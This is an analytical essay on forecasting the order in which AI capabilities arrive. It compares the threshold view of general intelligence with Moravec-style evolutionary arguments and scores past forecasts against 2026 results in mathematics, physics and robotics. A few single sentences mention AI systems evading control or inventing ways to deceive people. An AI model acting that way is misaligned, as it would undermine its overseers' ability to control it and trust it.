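# Forecasting the Order in Which AI Capabilities Arrive

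## What it means to forecast an order, and how uneven AI is now

Most published forecasts about artificial intelligence are about dates, such as the year in which machines will match people at most kinds of work. Fewer are about the order in which AI will gain different abilities. A forecast of this order is a *sequence forecast*, and it can be a single claim that AI will gain one ability before another. People often make such claims without thinking of them as forecasts, when they call one job easy for a machine and another hard.

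AI capabilities have so far arrived in an order that looks backwards to anyone who thinks of intelligence as one general power. By late 2026, AI agents had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet there was no known case of an agent planning a wedding from start to finish, something many couples do themselves. Weddings come up in this subject because Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, used them and parties in her predictions.

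The puzzle is evidence against one method of predicting the order, which is to ask how much intelligence a task seems to take. Another method might do better, such as asking how much training data exists for the task or how easily someone can check the result. So the order could well be predictable even if intuitions about general intelligence don't predict it.

A lot of planning already depends on forecasts of the order in which AI capabilities will arrive. AI companies write safety policies in which specific test results trigger safeguards, and this works only if the tested ability appears before the danger does. A government that retrains clerks as care workers is betting that AI will take over clerical work well before care work. Some research plans hand much of AI safety research to AI systems, which depends on those systems becoming good at it before they become good at evading control.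 Plans like these can often still work if the predicted dates are off by several years, but they do much worse if the order is wrong.

### Capabilities, benchmarks and milestones

A *capability* is what an AI system can do on a stated class of tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter. By August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised an already-trained controller. Whether language models can control robots therefore depends on how the model connects to the robot.

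A forecast also needs to define its class of tasks carefully. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published in the newsletter Second Thoughts in August 2025, suggested that "judgement" and "insight" are crude labels that will each turn out to cover many different things. If so, a forecast that AI will gain judgement after it gains mathematics can't be tested, because nobody could say when AI had gained judgement.

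A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Benchmark scores are imperfect evidence of capabilities. Second Thoughts points out that benchmarks simplify both the input (a neatly packaged problem) and the output (an answer that is right or wrong). Code that passes every test can still be bloated or duplicate something already in the program, which causes problems later in a real project.

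A *milestone* is a specified achievement whose arrival people can date and judge. "AI can plan weddings" is too vague to be one. A closer attempt is "an agent books the venue, the caterer and the music for a wedding of at least fifty guests, no human does more than approve payments, and the wedding takes place." Even a well-drafted milestone records a demonstration, which can come later than the capability. A laboratory that proves a famous theorem will publish it at once, whereas an agent might plan a wedding without anyone hearing of it, or nobody may have seriously let one try. Some of the gap between AI's record on theorems and its record on weddings could reflect differences in effort and publicity rather than ability, but it seems unlikely that all of it does.

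### Getting the dates wrong and the order right

Suppose three milestones arrive within a few months of each other in 2030, and two forecasters had predicted them. All the dates here are invented.

| Milestone | Arrives | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | March 2030 | March 2040 | September 2030 |
| An agent plans a wedding | June 2030 | June 2045 | July 2030 |
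| An agent runs a small shop for a year | September 2030 | September 2050 | March 2030 |

The first forecaster misses every date by ten to twenty years and has the order exactly right. The second is never more than six months out and has the order exactly backwards. (Perfect dates would bring a perfect order with them, of course. But nobody has perfect dates, and when milestones fall close together a small error in each is enough to scramble them.)

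A forecast can get the order right even when its dates are wrong, because many abilities depend on a *common driver*, a cause that speeds or slows many of them together. Computing power is one example. A forecaster who expects it to grow at half its actual rate will predict every milestone too late, but the predicted order is unaffected if the error stretches the whole timeline without making any two milestones change places. This no longer holds when the driver matters much more for some abilities than for others.

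To score a sequence forecast one needs a measure that ignores dates, and the standard choice is a *rank correlation*, a number from -1 to 1 that says how far two orderings agree. One version, Kendall's tau, works on pairs. Take every possible pair of milestones, let $C$ be the number of pairs that the forecast has in the right order and $D$ the number it has in the wrong order, and (if there are no ties) compute

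$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Three milestones make three pairs. The first forecaster has all three right, so $\tau = 1$; the second has all three wrong, so $\tau = -1$. A forecaster who had merely swapped the wedding and the shop would have two pairs right and one wrong, and would score 1/3. Spearman's rho, the other common version, starts instead from the difference $d$ between each milestone's forecast rank and its actual rank:

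$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of milestones. For that same swap it gives 1/2. Neither number is wrong, but a tau from one study and a rho from another are not comparable.

Correctly predicting the order of a short list is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Three milestones have only six possible orders, so a random guess has a one in six chance of being entirely right. With ten milestones, the chance falls to about one in 3.6 million.

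Forecasting milestones in pairs also has a practical advantage, because a forecast about which comes first can be resolved as soon as one of them arrives. The forecast "AI will prove a famous open theorem before it plans a wedding" had come true by late 2026, although AI had not yet planned a wedding. But when two milestones arrive within weeks of each other, their order may depend mostly on how they were worded, so a forecaster deserves little credit or blame for it.

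### Two senses of "general intelligence"

Much of the surprise about the order comes from the two meanings of "general intelligence." It can mean competence across many tasks. OpenAI's charter uses roughly this meaning when it describes artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This description covers what the systems can do but leaves open why they can do it. General intelligence can also mean a single underlying ability that a system can have more or less of, and that causes its competence at tasks as different as writing a proof and making a seating plan.

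We have reason to expect abilities to arrive together if they share a single cause, but not just because a system has a broad range of them. A large hospital is general in the sense of breadth, since it treats hearts, bones and eyes. But it had to hire a specialist for each, and hiring the eye surgeon didn't help it treat bones, so it could have added its departments in any order over fifty years. In a town with one power station, however, the lamps all come on when somebody starts the generator.

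Even then, the conclusion needs a further assumption about how much of the general power each task requires and how fast that power grows. Let $g(t)$ be the amount of the power that AI has at time $t$, and suppose task $i$ becomes possible once $g$ reaches $d_i$. If $g$ rises at a steady rate $r$, task $j$ arrives $(d_j - d_i)/r$ after task $i$. The two arrive nearly together if they need similar amounts of the power or if it grows fast. If they need very different amounts and growth is slow, they can arrive years apart even though both depend on the same general power.

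This means that the single-cause view is not refuted outright if AI can prove theorems but can't plan a wedding. Its defender can answer that planning a wedding needs more of the same power. But unless the defender can measure how much of that power each task needs before AI does it, the view fits any order and so predicts none. The natural measure is how hard people find the task, and that measure seems to have failed here.

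The two senses also differ over transfer, or whether getting better at one thing makes a system better at another. Second Thoughts asks whether a model that acquired judgement in mathematics or coding would have a big head start in messier fields, and leaves the question open. The model should have one if there is a single cause, but may not if there is only breadth. Statisticians look in test scores for traces of a shared cause, which they call a *general factor*, though several different causes that grow together would leave similar traces.

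### AI's abilities in December 2026

People usually call AI's pattern of abilities "jagged". The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use the language model GPT-4. On ordinary consulting tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The tasks looked similarly hard to a person. An *uneven profile* is a pattern like this, with strengths and weaknesses unlike any human's.

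Three years later AI's strengths are far greater, and the most striking is mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by AI agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions it along with AI's proof of the "dying percolation conjecture", which says that a random network has no infinite connected cluster at the exact density where one is about to form. The paper adds that in some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

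The researchers collected 50 unpublished research calculations from their own subject, theoretical physics, and gave them to five AI agents with no hints. Each calculation would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without web search. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, until the experts who wrote those problems found errors in their own solutions. Each agent went through the set only once, so a difference of two or three problems means little, but the general level of performance is clear.

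Yet Chandra and colleagues report that no autonomous agent has made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a worthwhile question and turned it into something that can be calculated. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is just as interesting, and when asked to propose problems, they dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. This is an impression that the researchers could not quantify. If it is right, AI's abilities are uneven even within a single profession, because agents match or beat experts at calculating but lag behind them in deciding what to calculate.

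Robotics is further behind, though the figures need careful reading. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests language models on controlling a simulated humanoid across ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes per task with different rooms and lighting. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored 41.2% across 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

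The reported success rate was much higher in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed parts with 96% success, by the company's figures in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which also notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial. Doing one familiar job in one setting is a different capability from doing sixteen varied jobs, so 96% on the first is compatible with 41% on the second. A sequence forecast therefore needs narrower categories than "robotics" or "physics".

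Specialists also misjudge the order within their own field. The designer of a deliberately hard set of tasks for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought robots would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, which amounted to a forecast that force sensing had to come first. The company Physical Intelligence trained robots to do both tasks by vision alone, using more video demonstrations.

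The gap between mathematics and robotics is also changing quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2% on the two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Most real-robot tasks remain unsolved and the robots are still slow, but general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system with an architecture dedicated to robot control.

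That last result, in which models known mainly for text and code overtook the specialists at moving objects, is roughly what one would expect if AI's abilities had a shared cause. It is hard to reconcile with reading the uneven profile as proof that those abilities are unrelated. But in the simulated humanoid test, the models carry code from practice into the scored scenes, so part of what looks like a new physical skill may be programming skill applied to a robot. Leaderboards alone can't distinguish new physical skill from programming skill.

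## The view that general intelligence brings abilities together

The main argument that many abilities share a cause starts from humans, who prove theorems, design bridges and run companies. Evolution can't have selected for each of these abilities separately, because our ancestors did none of these things while their brains were evolving. On the *threshold view*, humans can do them all because general intelligence has a core, and a system that has this core gains most abilities at about the same time. A machine that acquired the core should then gain science, engineering and strategy together.

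The view's best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on that danger, *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Nate Soares argue for the view by comparing humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Humans outdo both with aircraft and submersibles, though our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

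Our brains also have no obvious special equipment for engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that human and chimpanzee brains share the same main parts, and that the largest visible difference is that ours are three or four times bigger. Their argument doesn't require the brain to have changed suddenly, because a small change in quantity can have a huge effect. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to $k$ new ones, then after $n$ generations there are $k^n$ times as many as at the start. After a thousand generations, $k = 0.99$ leaves one neutron for every 23,000 at the start, while $k = 1.01$ leaves about 21,000 for every one.

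The human case is good evidence that one system can gain many abilities without separate training for each, but weaker evidence that those abilities can't come separately. Evolution never selected for theorem-proving, so when humans began to prove theorems they had to reuse something they already had. An AI company can train a system on theorems directly, and we can't tell from human history what would happen then.

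Yudkowsky answers that direct training would often produce the shared machinery anyway. In a September 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, a researcher then working on AI governance, he drew an analogy to driving, saying that a system trained to drive red cars superbly would have at least some ability to drive blue ones. He thought people who see theorem-proving and toolmaking as separate don't know what the two have in common. If they did, they would find it more plausible that skill at proofs carries over to chipping handaxes and manipulating people.

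Everyone agrees that driving two cars that differ only in paint takes the same ability. People disagree about whether proving a theorem and running a company are nearly as alike. Yudkowsky said he had had little luck explaining to anyone what such tasks have in common. He also declines to list publicly what current systems lack, in case the list helps someone build AGI (artificial general intelligence). He may have good reason not to share it, but this leaves other people with little to check.

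Yudkowsky did have some evidence from AI. The economist Robin Hanson had argued against him years earlier that AI would need separate training in many domains, with little carrying over from one to another. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, generalised more than even Yudkowsky had argued for, and with a simpler design. Ngo accepted this as a point against Hanson. But he also took GPT-3 as evidence against Yudkowsky, because it could do some reasoning tasks without showing much sign of pursuing goals.

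The threshold view only partly predicts the order in which abilities arrive. Abilities that need the core should arrive soon after it does, but those that don't could arrive at any time before. A forecaster therefore has to know which abilities need the core.

### Chess and "AI-complete" problems

Many people once thought that playing chess at the highest level would require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it would rather discuss poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could play only chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

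In the 1980s researchers began to call some problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving any one of them would require solving artificial intelligence as a whole. The name imitates "NP-complete", a term for certain problems in computer science. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, which mathematicians prove by showing how to translate one problem into another. Nobody supplied such translations for the AI-complete problems, so the label rested on intuition.

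Understanding language was the standard example of an ability that couldn't arrive alone. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that a machine couldn't reliably translate "the box was in the pen", because it would have to know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. Understanding a sentence can require knowledge of any fact, so full understanding seemed to need general intelligence. Language models now translate sentences like this easily, and people built them without first having to reproduce the rest of human ability.

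One can reply that this isn't *full* understanding. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He expected AI to pass only restricted versions before the world ends, which he thinks will happen soon after AGI. To pass an unrestricted version, a machine would need all of a person's abilities and more, since the judge might itself be an AGI. That is probably right, but a test that requires every ability can't be passed until every ability has arrived, so the claim has almost no content as a forecast of their order.

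Ngo drew a different lesson from this history. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), which includes comments by Yudkowsky, he listed chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding as tasks that AI had mastered with far less generality than people expected it to need. He expected the same to happen with theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. By 2026, this forecast looked good for theorem-proving and much of programming.

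Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Deep Blue was narrow, but they argue that later progress led to more general methods. The methods that won at chess did not win at Go, and this harder problem forced researchers to find a more general one. DeepMind's AlphaGo won at Go, and a variant of its algorithm went on to break records in chess and play Atari games well, though AlphaGo's successors still couldn't fetch milk from a shop. If Anyone Builds It concludes that generality "admits of degrees". This claim is milder than Hofstadter's and fits the record better. It implies that some abilities will arrive in clusters, but not how large the clusters will be.

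### What Ngo and Yudkowsky expected in 2021

In the part of their debate published in February 2022, Ngo also asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions, around 2008 to 2015, of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky replied that none especially came to mind, and that on his model he wasn't supposed to know such things, barring "a rare flash of predictability". So the uneven progress since then hasn't refuted a forecast of his about the order before AGI, because he hadn't made one, but his theory was also no guide to that order.

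Ngo then tried to show that the theory had an awkward consequence. Yudkowsky had long held that the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee, because people all have the same kind of brain. Ngo imagined AI becoming better than a village idiot at scientific research before anyone builds AGI. An AI without the core of general intelligence would then have overtaken a person who has it. If the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is so small, Ngo argued, it would be a strange coincidence for AI without the core to get stuck there, so it should go on to overtake Einstein too.

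Yudkowsky rejected the opening supposition, as he had to in order to avoid this conclusion. He suspected that AI without much general intelligence would remain below the village idiot at science. He conceded that the gap was a little wider than he used to think, since DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional strength to beating everyone. Ngo called the main claim "a strong prediction".

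Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble turning this view into a test. Ngo replaced the village idiot with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence and proposed giving that person an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers about inflation with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3's skill at remixing sentences about economics had about as much to do with science as a calculator's skill at arithmetic. Even an AI that could debate an economics professor competently wouldn't impress him if it had read the arguments somewhere. Ngo found this reasonable but noticed that it left few tests on which they would predict different results.

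By 2026, GPT-6 Astra had provided a better test of Yudkowsky's prediction. It solved physics calculations for Chandra and colleagues, most of which a person at the 10th percentile could not have begun. Either GPT-6 Astra lacks the core of general intelligence, and the prediction was wrong for at least this part of science, or it has the core, and the core was not enough to let AI run a company or plan a wedding.

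Yudkowsky could say that calculation isn't science in the sense he meant. When Ngo asked him what inventing nanotechnology would take, he mentioned working out which questions to ask and finding new ways to represent them. Chandra and colleagues found that AI agents were weak at choosing questions, so the distinction has some basis. But the agents could propose physics problems, though dull ones, and the village idiot couldn't. For now, AI's ability to choose problems seems to lie inside the narrow gap where Ngo thought it would be strange for AI to get stuck. Either that gap is wider than both of them assumed or AI is passing through it quickly.

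Some of their other expectations about order have held up. Ngo predicted that a machine could do mathematics, like Go, by "shallow" means (memorising and searching very many patterns, without deep understanding). Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science. He was "pretty fine" with the idea that AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends, but far less so with the idea that it might design molecular machinery. Mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI's help in November 2026, and nobody has the molecular machinery.

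This forecast got the order right, but it relied mainly on a judgement about which tasks shallow methods could handle, and little on the idea of a core. Yudkowsky acknowledged that such judgements are hard to make in advance. He said that someone looking in 2014 for the next big surprise would have picked self-driving cars over Go. Ngo suggested a simple rule of looking for the most similar task that AI has already done. Go resembles chess, so under this rule AI should master Go too. Yudkowsky objected that the chess techniques had already failed at Go.

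Another risk is that people will call a task shallow only after AI has done it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that theorem-proving draws on deep abilities that carry over to other tasks. But in the same conversation he allowed that a shallow system might prove the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by learning a huge number of proof patterns through self-play. A proof by AI is therefore compatible with his theory whether or not the system can do anything else. To test the theory with such a proof, someone would need to determine, without looking at the system's other abilities, how it found the proof.

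### AIs that run companies but are poor at science

Yudkowsky did think one combination of abilities was unlikely. He said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AGIs that hold humanlike conversations and are ambitious enough to run their own corporations but are still not much good at science.

It's tempting to say that the uneven AI of 2026 has proved him wrong. It hasn't, because this combination never occurred. Write $C$ for humanlike conversation, $R$ for running a company and $S$ for being good at science. His intuition was that the state

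$$C \text{ and } R \text{ and not } S$$

would not last long. In other words, once AI can both converse and run companies, skill at science should follow soon. By late 2026 AI could converse, but there was no known case of an AI founding and running a substantial company without human help. So $R$ was missing, and the intuition has had no test. (Law and money may be obstacles to $R$ as well as ability, so the first such company could come some time after the first AI capable of running one.)

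Instead, AI became strong at mathematics and at calculation in physics without becoming able to run a company. This tests a broader claim, that solving hard technical problems and running a company both need the core. If they do, an AI that solves such problems at an expert's level should soon be able to run a company. The result is harder to explain for someone who held this broader claim than for Yudkowsky, who had already made an exception for mathematics. But the more exceptions a defender makes, the fewer abilities the core can explain.

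In 2023, Yudkowsky said he had made a mistake, because GPT-4 was staying in "a weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. AI was always going to gain its abilities in some order, but he had found it much easier to visualise the endpoint, where a system has all of them, than the stages where it has only some. He called this habit a bias and thought the mistake had been somewhat predictable.

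This diagnosis seems right, and it probably applies to many other people. A person can hold firm views about what a complete AGI would be like without having thought about which abilities would come before it, and may not notice the omission until incomplete systems arrive.

When asked how much his model of intelligence itself had changed, however, Yudkowsky answered, "Very little." The two answers are consistent, because the theory could still be right if his error was a failure of imagination. But then the theory must always have been compatible with a long period in which AI has some abilities and lacks others, so no one could have used it to predict that the period would be short.

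### If general intelligence is all or nothing

A stricter version of the threshold view gives clearer predictions. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either is generally intelligent or isn't. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program given enough time and memory. A computer that falls just short of Turing-completeness is limited in a way that extra speed can't fix. Ruthenis thinks human minds have a similar universality, since with pen and paper we seem able to understand any system that we can break into parts.

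On this version of the view, mathematical ability can't be separated from other abilities. Different fields of mathematics study objects that behave in very different ways, so a system that could invent a new field would have to master unfamiliar abstractions on its own. Ruthenis argues that such a system would have the basic machinery to invent anything else, including ways to deceive people. Without that ability, a system would not be much use and would not contribute new results.

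AI systems have recently proved new results. Either these systems are generally intelligent in Ruthenis's sense, or a system can be very useful in research without being so. If the second is true, then the claim that nothing lies between a generally intelligent system and one of little use is false. The claim about inventing new *fields* could still hold, because proving an existing conjecture may not require a new field.

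The other option, which Ruthenis allows, is that general intelligence could appear in a weak form, with little computing power and little control over the rest of the system. Homo sapiens, after all, spent many thousands of years hunting and gathering before building cities. This option is hard to rule out because a weak general intelligence would behave almost exactly like a system without any, and Ruthenis doubts that anyone could tell them apart from outside. If the core can come years before the abilities, the theory is compatible with AI's uneven profile, but it loses the prediction that makes it useful for forecasting order.

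One reader raised two objections in the comments. The first was that Turing-completeness is such a low bar that some absurdly simple systems meet it, so a threshold for minds might be just as low, and neural networks might have crossed it decades ago without anything dramatic happening. The second was that people once thought logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each needed a general core, and each "turned out to be de-composable as any other technology is".

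Ruthenis replied that if general intelligence didn't exist, we should find animals whose thinking we can't follow at all, such as octopuses that regularly succeed by means we can't make sense of. But we can usually work out what an animal is doing and why. This is some reason to think human minds are general, but it has little bearing on whether a machine needs the same generality to prove a theorem.

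### The reply that the core is still missing

Defenders of the threshold view can answer most of this evidence by saying that current AI doesn't have the core yet. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that today's systems may lack some important component and make up for it with massive practice and memorisation on tasks where practice is enough. In that case, AI would be strong on those tasks and weak elsewhere until somebody supplied the missing component. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how far off that is. It might take a somewhat larger model, one clever invention or four more breakthroughs.

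Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, is more definite. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack and always will. His evidence is again the human brain. Eight billion people share one brain design, simple enough to fit in a small genome, and those who want to do industrial design or operate an unfamiliar robot can learn to do it. AI companies, by contrast, put enormous amounts of computing power and engineering work into making language models useful. Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm to make that work unnecessary. He thinks that once this algorithm looks at all impressive, it may need only zero to thirty person-years of further research to outdo humans in essentially every field.

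On this version of the threshold view, language models will go on gaining abilities unevenly, and then a new kind of AI will gain nearly all of them within a short time. Byrnes also predicts that language models will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention. As of late 2026, no language model was known to have done this.

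People who believe in a core of general intelligence expect a system without it to have uneven abilities, but so do people who think there is no such core. AI's uneven abilities therefore can't show whether the core is missing. To settle that, we need evidence from cases where the two sides predict different results.

Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much a system learns, not by how much it knows. They compare Alice, who has memorised her routes around a new town, with Beth, who has studied a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth will do better everywhere else. Researchers could look for the same difference in an AI by removing a whole scientific field from its training data, giving it the problems that led people to create the field, and seeing whether it reinvents the field. Ruthenis considers the related idea of training an AI only on what people knew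 at some past date and then asking it for later discoveries. The date is hard to choose, because with a gap of a few years the AI might succeed just by combining known ideas that no single person had read together, while with a gap of eighty years most humans would fail too.

Timing also tests the threshold view. Suppose that in 2029 a language model founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars a year unaided. Byrnes would be wrong about language models, but a defender of the threshold view could say that this model had acquired the core of general intelligence. The same model should then be able, within a year or two, to start new sciences and to learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in an afternoon. If those abilities instead arrived in 2034 and 2041, each after its own long training programme, the claim that a single core had been missing would be very hard to defend.

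## The view that evolution shows what machines will find hard

People who hold the threshold view cite human evolution as evidence that abilities arrive together, while others cite it as evidence of which abilities AI will gain first. Their argument grew out of *Moravec's paradox*, an observation that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec made in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move.

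Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, described how AI researchers discovered that seeing and handling objects was harder to program than reasoning. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems, about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

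Moravec argued that for hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and in absolute terms we aren't very good at it. We don't notice how impressive our sight and movement are, because every other person and most animals can see and move well too.

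Even so, Moravec underestimated how hard physical work would be. He forecast that general-purpose robots would cook gourmet meals, clean bathrooms and tune up cars between 2000 and 2010. Robots that could learn, then simulate their surroundings, and finally reason would follow at ten-year intervals. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that in September 2026 there was still no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that the public could try. Moravec did better on programs without bodies, which he expected to reason at a superhuman level within about forty years.

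### From the size of the genome to a forecasting rule

How long ago a skill evolved can't alone explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Ege Erdil gives this example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), which he wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He then builds a more detailed argument, though he calls the piece speculative.

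Erdil begins by comparing the information in the brain with the information in the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which he puts at 400 megabytes. The brain's connections would therefore take up about 250,000 times as much space as the whole genome, so the genome can't list them. It has room only for the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. In AI terms, evolution corresponds to designing the network and the training method, and a human life corresponds to the training run.

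Erdil then compares that training run with the training of an AI. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per second. A person lives for about a billion ($10^9$) seconds before the age of 30, so the total is

$$10^{9} \times \left(10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{16}\right) = 10^{23} \text{ to } 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computing power as the human brain, and far more data. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. The brain must therefore have better methods, though not for every task. A language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them, which no person can do.

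The brain's advantage over machines should be largest for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, because natural selection works slowly and improves only what helps an animal leave descendants. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but reasoning is too new. Communication is old enough, but speaking well is of little use to an animal whose companions can't understand it, so there was little pressure to improve it until human culture began to develop rapidly.

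The last step explains why people get the order wrong. People differ little in the skills that evolution has tuned most. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anybody else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. We tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people are ahead of the rest, so tasks that everyone does well look easy. From this Erdil derives the rule that AI should automate a task earlier the wider the gap is between the median person and the best people after equal training. Training has to be equal because a gap that comes from practice, such as the one between violinists and people who have never played, is no evidence about evolution. Erdil treats the rule as one signal among several. He also expects AI to automate tasks earlier when it can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

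The argument has a weak point that Erdil partly acknowledges. Extra time helps evolution only if a better design exists, and one of his reasons for thinking evolution found much better designs is that AI still performs poorly on some tasks. This reasoning is circular, because it treats AI's failures as evidence of the heavy tuning that is supposed to predict them.

The gap between the median and the best also depends on the unit of measurement. After equal training, the best tennis player might beat the median player in every match while hitting the ball only a little harder. The gap is enormous if we count matches and small if we measure ball speed, so the rule predicts that robots will master tennis early in the first case and late in the second. Erdil gives no unit that would work for both tennis and theorems, although he concedes that the rule doesn't always work well.

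### Scoring the list from December 2024

Erdil used this reasoning to name some tasks that AI would partly or fully automate earlier than other work, and some jobs that would take longer to automate.

| Task or job | Forecast | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science | Early | Right for proofs and calculations |
| Software engineering | Early | Right |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Right for music and pictures, unclear for novels |
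| Parts of senior management | Early | Unclear |
| Car mechanics | Late | Right so far |
| Plumbers | Late | Right so far |
| Surgeons | Late | Right so far |

Of the forecasts on the list, the one for mathematics has held up best. AI has proved famous conjectures since Erdil wrote. He thought the only obstacle was a shortage of good training data, which he expected developers to overcome by paying people to write more and generating the rest. In science, the forecast has held for calculation, but AI agents still seem poor at choosing which problems to work on.

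He deserves less credit for his forecasts about software and art, because AI could already write working code and make songs and pictures in 2024. His forecast about novels can't be scored, since he didn't say how good the novels had to be.

Management is also hard to score, because there is no good measure of how AI affects managers' work. Erdil expected AI to make senior managers much more productive without taking over their jobs, partly for legal and social reasons and partly because there is little data on what managers do. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts, provides some evidence about office work in general. In June 2026 the best agent completed only 20.6% of the tasks. If AI turns out to be late at management, this will count against the rule, because Erdil thinks the best managers are far better than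 typical ones.

Surgery is the most informative item on the late list. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins reported that a robot had removed all eight gallbladders it attempted on its own, in a procedure with 17 steps. But the organs were outside a living body, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or movement. Nordqvist (2026) writes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control the robots used in hospitals.

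Humanoid robots also performed two operations on pigs in July 2026 (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). However, human surgeons controlled them remotely (Curl, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, 2026). This suggests that robot hands are already good enough for some surgery when a human controls them. The robots lack perception and control, which should be the hard parts according to Erdil's argument.

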